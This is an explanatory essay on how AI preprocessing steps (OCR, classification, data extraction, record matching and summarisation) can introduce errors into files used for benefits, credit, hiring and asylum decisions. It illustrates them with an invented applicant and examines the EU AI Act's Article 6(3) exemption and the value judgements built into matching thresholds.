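# How AI preprocessing of documents and records affects decisions on credit, benefits, hiring and immigration

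## How documents and records become the file a decision rests on

Offices that decide on benefits, loans, job applications and asylum claims rarely work from the original documents alone. Before an official looks at a case, software may have turned the scans into text, sorted the pages, copied figures and dates into a database, looked the applicant up in other databases and written a summary. Preprocessing covers these steps and anything else that prepares documents or records before someone assesses the case.

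Public agencies already use AI for much of this work. The US Social Security Administration (SSA, 2024) lists tools that extract data from scanned pay stubs and read handwriting on standard forms, and one meant to help staff find relevant content in medical records. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a transparency record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), describes software that processes about 25,000 letters a day. One tool looks for signs that the writer needs urgent help, and another labels the letter by subject.

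Agencies tend to regard this work as clerical. DWP states that its letter software neither makes nor influences decisions on entitlement. Social Security Scotland uses a tool named Document Understanding on claims for two disability benefits. In *AI Document Understanding system* (2025), a reply to an information request, the agency says it needed no external advice because the tool considers no personal attributes. The EU AI Act partly supports this view. It puts strict duties on high-risk systems, which are classified by their intended use and include many used in benefits, credit, hiring and migration. But Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work and do not materially influence a decision, meaning that they have no effect on its substance and therefore none on its outcome.

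Clerical steps go wrong, and their errors can change who gets credit, benefits, a job or the right to stay, so calling these steps neutral seems questionable.

### From payslip to decision

Ana Petrova, an invented applicant, is a warehouse worker born on 1 January 1990. She applies for a rent supplement open to people who earned an average of no more than €1,650 a month over the last three months. She photographs her payslips for March, April and May, which show €1,610, €1,590 and €1,640, and adds a letter from her employer announcing shorter hours from June. Her average is about €1,613, so she qualifies. The software will make more mistakes with her file than one applicant would normally face, so that the example can show where each kind occurs.

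The process starts with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into characters. Software often cleans up the picture first. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline at the Singaporean bank OCBC that crops blank borders, straightens crooked lines, evens out the contrast and suppresses stains and shadows. Ana's May payslip has a crease across the pay line, and the OCR engine reads €1,640 as €1,840.

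The uncertainty is still recorded at this point. OCR engines commonly attach a confidence score to each word or character, and this one gives "1,840" a score of 0.62, while the words around it get 0.99. An office could send every low-scoring reading to a human reviewer. However, *RaV-IDP* (2026), a paper on checking extracted data against the original page, points out that these scores come from the model's own probabilities, with no comparison to the document. An engine can therefore give a wrong reading a high score.

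Document classification assigns a document to a category, such as "payslip" or "medical record". Some systems do this before OCR and others after. *Operationalizing Document AI* (Fehlis, Bengfort and colleagues, 2026) describes a production system that starts with classification, comparing an image of each page with stored examples. The system accepts the label if the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.7, as it does for about 96% of pages, and sends the rest to a larger, more expensive model. The label determines which data fields the system looks for, so a misclassified page goes to the wrong extraction routine.

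The system labels Ana's letter from her employer "general correspondence" with a confidence of 0.74. It has no instruction to look for pay or working hours in documents with that label, so the scan stays in the archive but its contents are not passed on. This is an omission, meaning that relevant information in the source is missing from the output.

Extraction, in the broad sense, means turning a document, image or recording into text, data fields or a summary. It includes both OCR and the narrower step that follows, filling in named fields. Fehlis and colleagues join the OCR text of all the pages in order and send it to a language model with an instruction written for that type of form and a template of the fields to fill. The model returns pairs of field and value. In Ana's file, one pair is "May pay: 1,840". The 0.62 stays in the OCR output because the template has no field for how certain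 the reading is. Her average rises to €1,680, which is €30 over the limit. Pay is a decisive field here, one whose value can change the outcome of a case. A misspelling in the employer's address would probably have done no harm.

The office now needs to find out whether Ana already receives a supplement elsewhere. This requires record matching, which means deciding whether two records refer to the same person. Where databases share no reliable identity number, software has to compare names, birth dates and addresses. The Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* explains how the UK ministry links court, prison and probation records with Splink, an open-source tool. A statistical model estimates the probability that two records belong to the same person, based on how much more often their pattern of agreements and differences occurs between records of one person than between records of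 strangers. Pairs above a chosen threshold count as the same person and receive a common identifier, usually without human review.

Suppose another district holds a record for an Anna Petrova whose birth date nobody knew, so a clerk entered 1 January 1990. Her record and Ana's score 0.96 as a match, above the threshold of 0.95, so Ana's file now shows a supplement she has never received. Ministry of Justice (2026) warns that such placeholder birth dates create false matches, in an account of running Splink week by week.

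A false match treats two people's records as one person's, while a missed match treats one person's records as belonging to different people. Raising the match probability threshold reduces false matches but increases missed ones, so no setting is simply correct. The ministry publishes its linked identifiers at three thresholds for analysts to choose from, and says that operational uses usually need tighter thresholds and more manual review. Its simplified table layout has columns for the source record, person identifier and date but not for the match probability, so someone working from such a table cannot tell a match with a probability of 0.96 from one with a probability of 0.9999.

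A language model then condenses the file: in work, average income €1,680, already receives a rent supplement in another district. This kind of help is useful to agencies when files are long. The Australian Department of Veterans' Affairs, facing 82,645 claims, has developed a proof of concept that extracts specific medical details from the attached documents, according to iTnews' *Veterans' Affairs tests using AI to tackle 82,645 unprocessed claims*. In Ana's case, the model summarized the file accurately and made nothing up, but the file contains errors.

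The caseworker reads two grounds for refusal. She could open the scan of the May payslip and make out the 4 and the 6 under the crease, but nothing on the screen gives her a particular reason to. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine missed, also makes her less likely to look. Researchers have run experiments to measure how strong this bias is.

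### Keeping the doubt on record

The technology allows an office to keep a record of uncertainty. *Document extraction to accelerate application processing* (2025), by the US government's Public Benefits Studio, describes a prototype for benefits offices that shows every extracted value in an editable field next to the image of the form. Ana's caseworker would have seen the creased payslip while checking the values. After that check, the prototype exports the data as a CSV or JSON file for the agency's other systems, and anyone who opens the CSV later sees only the values. At OCBC, the extraction model can add a remark where a value looks ambiguous, and regulation requires analysts to confirm or correct every field.

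*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing a system that sorted 4,322 submissions to an EU consultation by topic. The system ties each item to a verbatim quote, keeps the output of every stage, and records which passages a quality filter withheld from the language model. Ana's caseworker would need a record of withheld passages like this one to find the employer's letter. The system is used for policy analysis, where nobody is waiting for a payment. A benefits office might find this way of working slow or expensive, but the system shows that leaving doubt out of a file entry is a design choice.

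For tools in daily use, the documented safeguards often address problems other than misread data. DWP's *CMG Return Letters processing* covers software that reads addresses off undelivered child-maintenance letters. If the software cannot extract an address, a human reviews the letter. The same record lists extracting a wrong address as a risk, but that error does not trigger the review because the software has still extracted an address.

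The error reports from Scotland have the same gap. Social Security Scotland's *Issues relating to AI Document Understanding and Client Advisor Knowledge Assist systems* (2025) lists 80 items where the software had trouble extracting fields from the application form and 3 PDF files it could not read, with no logged incidents and no complaints. Software can detect these failures by itself, but a 6 misread as an 8 would not appear in the list, so the list is poor evidence of whether wrong values were common or rare. The agency also acknowledges in *Reports and assessments relating to AI Document Understanding* (2025) that it had no formal targets or benchmarks for judging the tool.

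### Duplicate documents and duplicate people

Deduplication means finding repeated records or documents and merging, marking or removing them. The word covers two tasks that have little in common.

A hospital sometimes sends the same blood test twice, and the Social Security Administration (SSA) has an image-recognition tool that helps staff flag such duplicates in hearing cases. SSA's written policy, *Duplicate Evidence* (2018), defines a duplicate as an exact copy from the same source. A copy with new page numbers, stains or holes still counts as a duplicate, but one with an added handwritten treatment note does not. Nor does the same test result from a different clinic. These distinctions matter because the policy classes duplicates as non-essential to the disability decision. Software that compares images has to ignore a coffee stain but treat a doctor's handwritten note as new evidence,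 although the two may be about the same size on the page.

The other task is finding records that describe the same person. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020), a survey of the field, calls this matching "deduplication" within one database and "record linkage" across several. The survey also describes how software can then combine the matched records, which may conflict, into one representative record. If two linked records give different addresses, one address may be left out of the combined record.

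Benefits agencies look for people enrolled more than once to prevent double payment. The US Food and Nutrition Service (FNS) runs a clearinghouse through which states check whether someone already receives food assistance in another state. It went live in Iowa and Montana in February 2024, and all states are due to join by October 2027. Kansas DCF's *Business Processes*, the state's instructions to its staff, requires the check before benefits go out. Kansas sends data including surname, birth date and Social Security number, which identify a person much more reliably than the name and placeholder date that caused Ana's problems.

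Software can leave a person's file incomplete by wrongly discarding a document. It can also mistakenly merge two people's records, which adds facts about someone else that may look like fraud.

### Older and newer extraction tools

The oldest extraction tools follow rules that a programmer wrote, such as finding the words "net pay" and taking the number to the right. Public Benefits Studio used rules based on keywords and their position to recognise tax forms. Such rules work well as long as the forms stay the same. Han and colleagues, in their short history of the field, write that rule-based systems draw on expert knowledge but are inflexible.

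One DWP tool moved from older to newer methods while in service. DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching* describes software that matches a claimant's own description of their illness to the closest entry in an official list. From 2020 it compared spellings, so it matched "chronic fatigue" to chronic renal failure and a partially amputated foot to partial sight. In 2024 DWP replaced this method with a language model that converts each phrase into 384 numbers representing its meaning and picks the condition with the closest numbers. Accuracy improved a great deal. "Chronic fatigue" now becomes "fatigue", which DWP considers correct because fatigue is the key to the condition. That may be right, but the code omits that the illness is long-lasting, which may matter for a benefit meant for people whose health limits their work.

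Both versions return the closest match, even if it is not close, and an automated process registers the claim under it. An agent then reviews the case, and DWP trains its staff not to simply accept the result. Agents may find the newer version's errors harder to notice, because a model that works from meaning is more likely to make a plausible mistake than an obvious one, such as matching a claim about a foot to "partial sight".

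Larger language models can also interpret text. The one Fehlis and colleagues use works out which field an ambiguous phrase belongs to and infers from the surrounding text whether someone ticked a box. Still newer vision-language models process the page image directly and can do without OCR. Fehlis and colleagues decided against relying on one alone, partly because doing so makes it harder to keep word-level evidence of where a value came from.

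Han and colleagues use vision-language models only on pages that an earlier step has selected as relevant. That step filters out about 70% of pages and contributed more to accuracy than any other component they tested, but it can also discard a relevant page.

### Evidence from systems without AI

OECD researchers looking for mature, well-documented uses of AI in social security found only a limited number, so much of the best evidence on how preprocessing errors affect people comes from older systems, especially database matching that used fixed rules or simple statistics. That evidence is relevant to AI because the harm in Ana's case depended very little on how the software worked. A wrong figure or a false match enters the file as an ordinary entry, and what happens next depends on the eligibility rules, the caseworker's time and whether Ana can find out what went wrong. Those are the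 same whether a language model or a 1990s matching rule produced the entry. Error rates and typical kinds of error do not carry over from the older systems, so they have to be studied in the newer tools.

There are three main views on whether preprocessing steps are neutral. The first is that a step is procedural and carries little risk if it only prepares material and leaves the judgement to a human. The second is that preprocessing involves value judgements from the start, because someone has to choose the categories, the thresholds and what to leave out. The third is that calling a step "preparatory" does not establish whether it is neutral, and that each step should be judged by how much its output, including any errors, changes later decisions.

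## The case for treating procedural tasks as low risk

People who regard preprocessing as low risk point out first that these steps decide nothing. The OCR engine misread Ana Petrova's May pay as €1,840, but a caseworker refused her the rent supplement, applying an income limit that someone else had set. The caseworker could still have reached the right answer by opening the payslip, which was in the archive.

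Many of these steps also have a correct result that anyone can check. For example, Ana's payslip shows that she earned €1,640 in May. An office can therefore test an extraction tool on a few hundred old payslips before using it on a live case. No document shows the correct value for a credit score or for a prediction that a traveller will overstay a visa, so the person affected can hardly prove the software wrong. It makes sense to regulate software more strictly where its errors are harder to find. This argument is weaker for summaries, because two competent people would summarise the same file differently.

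Software also takes over work from people who make mistakes. Clerks mistype figures and misfile letters, and in Ana's case a clerk entered the placeholder birth date that led to the false match. The fair comparison is therefore between the tool and the clerk it replaces, and there is some evidence that people can review documents better with software than alone. But an agency can only make the comparison if it measures both, and Social Security Scotland had no benchmark for its tool.

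A tired clerk's mistakes are scattered across many files, while a tool that misreads one employer's payslip layout will probably misread it for everyone who works there. This is bad for that employer's staff, but once somebody notices the error, the office can find and correct all the affected files together.

Delay also harms applicants. Someone who qualifies for a rent supplement still has to pay the rent while the claim sits in a queue, and the backlog at Australia's Department of Veterans' Affairs shows how long such queues can get. In a hypothetical office with 10,000 eligible applicants, a new tool gets 9,950 of them a decision one month sooner, but its mistakes make the other 50 wait six months longer. The tool saves 9,950 months of waiting and adds 300, so a rule that kept it out would hurt far more people than it protected. But this calculation assumes that the 50 eventually get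 their money. If they never discover the error, they lose the supplement altogether, and faster decisions for others do not compensate an asylum seeker whom a government wrongly deports.

The remaining argument is that the EU's requirements for high-risk systems seem excessive for a tool that straightens scanned pages. The provider of a high-risk system has to manage risks, check training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Small vendors might stop selling preprocessing tools rather than do all this, and offices would then have to type in the figures by hand.

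Some evidence suggests that firms find the rules hard to prepare for. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, largely because guidance and standards were missing. Their complaint about standards was fair. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act, but the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems. Without standards, a large bank can pay lawyers to work out the requirements, but a firm of five people selling a payslip reader may not be able to. Still, the businesses were objecting to the high-risk rules in general and had an obvious interest in delay, so their lobbying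 does not show that regulation would keep useful document tools off the market.

### Article 6(3) of the AI Act

EU law adopts much of this reasoning. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight sensitive areas and, within them, the uses that make a system high-risk. These include evaluating whether someone qualifies for an essential public benefit, assessing a person's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and helping officials examine asylum claims. Article 6(3) then allows a provider, meaning the company or agency that develops a system or markets it under its own name, to take the system out of the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions:

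- (a) It performs a narrow procedural task.
- (b) It improves the result of something a person has already completed, for example by polishing the wording of a finished text.
- (c) It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's grading is an example.
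- (d) It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

Preprocessing mostly falls under (a) or (d). Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives three examples of narrow procedural tasks: turning unstructured data into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories and detecting duplicates. These correspond closely to extraction, document classification and deduplication. The recital's examples of preparatory tasks include indexing, searching and linking data, which seems to cover record matching. Together, the examples cover nearly every step that went wrong in Ana's file.

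The justification is that such systems typically do not materially influence a decision. For preparatory tasks, recital 53 also requires that the output have very low possible impact on the later assessment. A payslip reader arguably meets this standard when it works correctly, since the caseworker would have found the same figure on the page, but it fails when it misreads Ana's pay, because the error changes the outcome. The reasoning is much more convincing for software that rarely gets decisive fields wrong.

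Most of the detail on how to apply these conditions comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, still expects enforcement authorities to start from them. It gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and the end of 2026 as the target for a final version. No final version seems to have come out by early December, so the examples discussed here could still change.

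No system that profiles people can use the exemption. Profiling, a term the Act takes from data protection law, means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone's personal characteristics, such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Copying Ana's pay from a payslip involves data about her economic situation but does not evaluate her. The European Commission considers that profiling must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. DWP's tool for finding letters from people in urgent need would be harder to classify if an EU agency used it, because it infers something about the writer's condition.

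### Self-assessment, registration and the new dates

Providers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies. Before putting it on the market or into service, the provider must document its intended purpose, the Annex III use it falls under, the condition it meets and why it does no profiling. The provider must also register the system in an EU database, where agencies can check its status before buying it. No authority has to approve the assessment in advance, but authorities can ask for it later, order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

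The assessment does not have to include error rates, so a provider could complete it honestly without measuring how often its software misreads a payslip. The exemption also removes the Act's accuracy and oversight duties for high-risk systems, so those rules do not require the provider or the agency to measure this later, although data protection law still applies.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act to postpone the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up version of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, dates the regulation 8 July 2026. The rules for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. Some older systems have longer. The European Commission gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for high-risk systems meant for public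 authorities, and the end of 2030 for AI components of the EU's large shared databases, several of which hold visa or asylum records. For now, a benefits agency's software is free of the high-risk duties whether or not it qualifies for the exemption.

The amendment changed registration less. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), a summary of the text Parliament adopted on 16 June, describes how the amendment reduces the information providers must enter in the database. The Commission's draft guidelines, which already use the new dates, still list registration as a duty for exempted systems, so the duty appears to remain, but with a shorter form.

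The Commission can also add to the four conditions or modify them through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation that does not require reopening the whole AI Act.

### The Commission's narrow reading

The European Commission wants providers to interpret the exemption narrowly because it is an exception to rules that protect fundamental rights. Under condition (a), software may change the format or presentation of data or sort it into categories, but may not judge how valuable the data is for the decision. A system that scores or ranks documents, or labels them "useful" or "less useful", does not qualify.

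One of the Commission's examples closely resembles the first steps in Ana's case. Software in a visa office scans each file, converts the documents to text, sorts them into fixed folders such as "travel itinerary" and marks exact duplicates. It can be exempt as long as it does not hide documents, rank them by value, suggest next steps or assess credibility. The system that labelled the letter from Ana's employer "general correspondence" would probably pass this test, since the category was fixed in advance and the scan remained in the archive. But the label kept the news about her shorter hours out of the extracted data, so the caseworker was no more likely to see it than if the system had marked the letter "less useful".

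A narrow procedural task may take place during the assessment of a case, but a preparatory task must come before it. To decide whether a task is preparatory, the Commission looks at the task's role in the process and how close it is to the final human decision. The output may inform a caseworker if it is general, such as a list of the legal provisions that apply to a type of benefit, but the task is no longer preparatory if the system recommends an outcome or evaluates the individual case.

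A provider cannot keep a system out of the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, because the Commission treats human oversight as something high-risk systems need anyway. Human involvement can at most help show that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or an improvement to finished work.

A provider also cannot avoid the rules by splitting a system into parts. If several linked AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system, and parts that would have been exempt on their own lose the exemption. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. In one of the Commission's examples, an AI module calculates how often travellers on different routes overstay, and a conventional rules engine uses those rates to select named travellers for further checks. The combination is high-risk, although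 neither part would be on its own, because the AI module produces only group statistics and the rules engine is not AI.

A procedural tool linked to a high-risk system can remain exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not structure or feed outputs that materially influence the examination of a case. The Commission's examples suggest that it does not intend the second requirement to be read literally. A literal reading would deny the exemption to most extraction tools, because an office reads a payslip to feed the figure into an income calculation. Still, if an agency bought OCR, record matching and an AI eligibility assessment as one package, the whole package would probably be high-risk, including the payslip reader. A vendor selling the same payslip reader separately would have a better case for exemption, even though Ana's average would be €1,680 in both cases.

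It is also unclear how much risk an exempt system may carry. The Commission says that a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of whether it poses a significant risk, even though some risk may remain. In the same paragraph, it tells providers to interpret the conditions in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the outcome. Providers could therefore disagree about whether a tool that reads decisive fields needs careful scrutiny, or whether they can stop once they have established that its task is procedural.

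### Which tools qualify

The draft gives examples for each sector. The table shows those closest to preprocessing, along with some that the Commission considers high-risk.

| Sector | Exempt | High-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Organising information from CVs in a searchable database; checking a professional credential against an official register | Searching CV databases and producing a shortlist; background checks that produce a risk score |
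| Benefits | Summarising medical reports; translating applications; transcribing and summarising a conversation with an applicant; answering factual questions about an applicant, such as their age | Flagging possible inaccuracies or fraud for investigation; answering legal questions about an applicant's eligibility |
| Immigration | Filing documents under fixed labels; transcribing, translating or neutrally summarising interviews; highlighting word-for-word differences between statements | Checking whether documents are authentic; identifying discrepancies that affect credibility; inferring a person's origin from their speech |
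| Credit | No example | Scoring a person's creditworthiness from income and payment behaviour |

Some of the distinctions are clear. A tool that highlights that an asylum seeker gave two different dates leaves the official to decide what the difference means, unless it also calls the difference a credibility problem. The Commission also exempts a tool that extracts location metadata from someone's phone to show their travel route, as long as it lists all the data without favouring any of it.

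The hiring examples are less straightforward. The Commission exempts the CV database on the grounds that organising CVs has no material effect on recruitment, but treats software that searches databases and produces a shortlist as high-risk. Recruiters can only find what the first tool has recorded, so if it misses an applicant's welding certificate, that applicant will not appear in a search for welders. The Commission considers analysis that affects access to later stages to be filtering in practice, so its argument for exempting the CV database depends on the extraction being fairly complete.

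Credential checks raise a similar problem. The exempted tool compares, for instance, the membership number a lawyer provides with the bar association's register and returns either "confirmed" or "not confirmed". For a job that requires bar membership, this result is decisive. In the Commission's example, HR or legal staff follow up manually when there is an issue, which should catch many credentials wrongly marked "not confirmed". A wrong "confirmed" would probably get no such follow-up, but it would harm the employer and other applicants rather than the person whose record the software checked.

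A benefits office may use software to detect incomplete forms so that staff can return them to applicants. The Commission considers this procedural, but it classes flagging possible inaccuracies for investigation as high-risk because that can lead to delay, suspension or refusal. The distinction is reasonable when the software is right, since a missing signature is easier to establish than a false statement. But if the office returns a complete form by mistake, the applicant also has to wait and may miss a deadline.

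The draft gives no example of a credit system that falls under the high-risk use but qualifies for the exemption. Its examples of systems outside that use include software that helps applicants understand a form and software that detects forged income statements. The forgery detector stays outside even if the lender uses its output to assess creditworthiness, because Annex III excludes financial fraud detection from its entry on credit. The entry on benefits has no such exclusion, and the Commission classifies systems that flag benefits fraud as high-risk. The same software could therefore wrongly mark Ana's payslip as forged in a credit application and in a rent supplement application, but only the second would involve a high-risk system.

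A payslip reader used for loans can count as low risk only under the general conditions. It could qualify as a narrow procedural tool, like the document-to-text conversion in the visa example. If it were part of an AI scoring system, it would share that system's high-risk status.

### The difficulty with summaries

The Commission exempts software that summarises medical reports even when a caseworker will grant or refuse healthcare benefits based on the summary. It reasons that the system only summarises and that the caseworker must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding.

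The second reason is hard to reconcile with the efficiency argument. A caseworker who uses the summary to decide which pages to read saves time but is unlikely to notice what it omitted from the other pages. Reading the reports in full would reveal those omissions but save little time. The Commission recognises the general problem elsewhere in the draft, where it warns that the output of lie-detection tools in migration can significantly influence an official's decision through automation bias, even though the official has the final say. People may be even more willing to rely on a medical summary, because it is a much less dubious kind of evidence than a lie detector.

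Asylum interviews show the conflict more directly. The Commission says software may transcribe and translate them and produce neutral summaries for the file, which the UK Home Office has also tried. The software may not suggest an outcome, assess credibility, connect the applicant's statements to the legal test or add anything the applicant did not say. But the Commission also says that software materially influences an asylum case if it uses the substance of the case to prioritise evidence. Reducing a four-hour interview to two pages means choosing which statements to keep, and that probably requires prioritising some over others.

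The Commission's explicit limits on asylum summaries mostly cover what the software might add. They cover omissions less, although officials may find these harder to notice. Software that files asylum documents under fixed labels qualifies as low risk only if it leaves nothing out. The Commission does not set this condition for summaries, presumably because every summary leaves something out.

There are still good practical reasons to exempt these tools. Officials' own notes also leave things out, and the full interview remains available. Applying the high-risk rules to every transcription or summary tool could discourage offices from using them, and applicants would wait longer. The word "neutral" may also require more than it appears to. A summary that omits the date an applicant fled is not neutral in any useful sense if the claim depends on that date, so a regulator could argue that a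 tool prone to such omissions should not qualify.

This argument is harder to make because classification depends mainly on a tool's intended purpose rather than on how well the tool works. The provider sets out that purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents before the tool goes on the market. An agency that later changes the purpose, for example by having an exempted summary tool recommend decisions, can take on the provider's duties. But if the purpose stays the same, a tool that loses an important date in one interview out of twenty can qualify for the exemption just as one that does so in one out of ten thousand can. The exemption also removes the requirement to measure and declare the tool's accuracy, which the rules for high-risk systems would otherwise impose on the provider.

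## The case that preprocessing contains value judgements

The case for low risk is that preprocessing answers factual questions, such as whether Ana's payslip shows €1,640 or whether the two Petrova records belong to the same woman. Critics can accept this and still deny that the software is neutral. When the facts are uncertain, somebody has to decide how much certainty is enough to act on, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.

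### Inductive risk

This argument comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Rudner (1953) starts from the premises that scientists accept or reject hypotheses and that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

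Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. In 2000, Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* extended the argument about this risk from final conclusions to earlier steps, including how researchers label their data. Her example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin, a toxic pollutant, and looked for liver tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides again in 1980 and 1990, and the tumour counts changed each time. In 1990 the seven experts could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote.

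A pathologist who labels every borderline slide harmless will miss some cancers, which makes dioxin look safer than it is and may lead to lax regulation. Labeling them all cancerous may burden industry with unnecessary rules. Regulators who read only the final count cannot tell how the pathologists treated these slides, so they cannot weigh the risk themselves. Ana's caseworker has the same problem on reading in the file that Ana already receives a supplement.

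In this account, values help determine how much evidence is enough, but they do not count as evidence themselves. A pathologist who hopes that dioxin is safe must not treat that hope as a reason to call a slide harmless, and an office that wants to save money must not treat that wish as a reason to believe that two records match.

The argument also appears in AI research. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies it to a scientific competition to predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that these outcomes are unpredictable could make policy less effective, while the opposite mistake could encourage governments to rely on algorithms that do not work.

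### Choosing a threshold for record matches

Record matching makes it possible to put the argument in numbers. Let p be the probability that two records belong to the same person, C_F the cost of a false match and C_M the cost of a missed match, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If the office links the records, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it keeps them apart, the expected cost is p × C_M. Linking is the better choice when

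(1 − p) × C_F < p × C_M

Adding p × C_F to both sides gives C_F < p × (C_F + C_M), and therefore

p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

If a false match is nine times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is 0.9. If they are equally bad, it is 0.5. In 1968, Tepping proposed choosing links by their expected cost, according to *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution*.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the relative harm that a threshold implies. The office that refused Ana links records when the probability of a match is above 0.95, which is the best threshold only if a false match is 19 times as bad as a missed one. An office that considered it 30 times as bad would set the threshold at about 0.968. Ana's records scored 0.96, so that office would not have linked them.

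The office can't get this ratio from the records. Suppose the supplement is €300 a month. A missed match means the state pays someone €300 too much, and a false match means Ana gets €300 too little. Both errors cost the same in euros, so if only euros mattered, the office should link any pair of records that is even slightly more likely than not to belong to one person. But most people would probably say that €300 matters more to a warehouse worker earning about €1,600 than to the state. How much more is a judgement about whose losses count, and a finance ministry and a tenants' association could agree on all the facts and still disagree about it.

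Methods that don't explicitly rate how bad each error is still require such a choice. In the widely used Fellegi-Sunter method, users set the rates of false and missed matches they will tolerate, and the method then leaves as few pairs as possible undecided. *A Flexible Model for Record Linkage* (2024) uses a threshold of 0.5 to measure how well its method performs. It adds that someone who wanted an estimated share of wrong links below 10% would choose a threshold between 0.6 and 0.7. A default of 0.5 does no harm in a methods paper, but an agency that copied it would be treating false and missed matches as equally bad, perhaps without realising it.

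An office can also refer uncertain pairs to a human. *Confidentiality and linked data* (2019) describes a common arrangement with an upper threshold for matches, a lower one for non-matches and a "referred" band in between, and says that these thresholds codify human decisions. The width of the band depends on how much weight the office gives to the burden of a review. Suppose it gives a review a weight of 0.5, a missed match 1 and a false match 9, and that reviewers are always right. The office should then keep records apart when the probability of a match is below 0.5, link them when it is above about 0.94, and refer everything in between.

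*Bayesian Estimation of Bipartite Matchings for Record Linkage* (2016) derives a similar limit. In simple cases, software should link two records only if the probability of a false match is below the penalty for leaving the record undecided divided by the penalty for a false match. With the numbers above, that is 0.5/9, or about 6%. *Multifile Partitioning for Record Linkage and Duplicate Detection* (2021) notes that setting the penalty for indecision to infinity forces a decision on every record. An office with no staff to review matches has in effect done this.

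The same reasoning applies to document classification. A threshold of 0.7, like the one Fehlis and colleagues use, would accept the label on Ana's letter, which scored 0.74. If that score were a true probability, the label would have a 26% chance of being wrong, and accepting it would save one call to a larger model, which probably costs a few cents at most. That saving is worth the risk for an advertising leaflet but not for a letter that could affect someone's rent. A single threshold for all documents sets the same limit on risk for both.

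### Categories decide which differences count

Somebody also has to choose the categories. Bowker and Star (1999), in *Sorting Things Out*, argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. They consider this inescapable and not inherently bad, but still an ethical choice, because classifications bring advantages to some people and suffering to others. For example, US immigration authorities once classified some races and classes as more desirable, which led to quotas that favoured wealthy people from Northern and Western Europe.

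The prejudice in that example is obvious, but people can also disagree about categories in good faith. In 1997, a US government directive allowed people to choose more than one race in official statistics, including the census. People who identified as multiracial marched in Washington over the issue, while many African-American and Hispanic civil rights groups opposed the option because they feared losing distinctions that mattered for policy. More data about the population could not have shown which list of categories was correct.

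Ana's letter was labelled "general correspondence", a category for documents that the designers did not plan for. They expected payslips but not letters about working hours. An office with many claimants on irregular shifts might have added a category for these letters. Such omissions will mostly affect people who prove their circumstances with unusual documents, such as someone with three part-time jobs or a foreign employer.

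Bertaglia and colleagues noticed similar effects in their own system for sorting consultation responses. They gave the language model seven topics but allowed it to add others, and 11.4% of the items it extracted fell outside the seven. These included concerns about age verification and digital ownership that a fixed list would have missed. Their quality filter scores paragraphs with a formula that rewards length and letters and penalises digits. It works well on ordinary prose but badly on tables and short formulaic statements, which make up almost all of a payslip. Bertaglia and colleagues describe such settings as interpretive choices with real consequences.

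Many categories come from the law, and software only applies them. The rent supplement depends on three months' income because legislators decided it should, and people who dislike the rule can campaign to change it. The argument that categories contain value judgements is stronger where the law leaves the categories open and a developer chooses them.

Language models can make these choices harder to see. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, describe how a model given a term with several legitimate meanings picks one and presents the result as settled. Suppose a benefits office asks a model to extract the size of each household, and one applicant's son studies in another city but comes home every weekend. The model enters "3" or "4", and the caseworker never learns that the answer was open to interpretation. A clerk might make the same choice silently, but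 Gur-Arieh and colleagues point out that institutions normally settle such questions through recognisable procedures, with an identifiable author whose decision people can contest.

### Summaries have to select

Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) objects to the UK Home Office's use of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to summarise asylum interviews. The British digital rights group argues that summarising a case necessarily means selecting, simplifying and omitting information, and that the omissions may affect the outcome in ways that are neither transparent nor predictable. The Home Office describes its tools as aids, but the group responds that they shape the information officials use to make their decisions.

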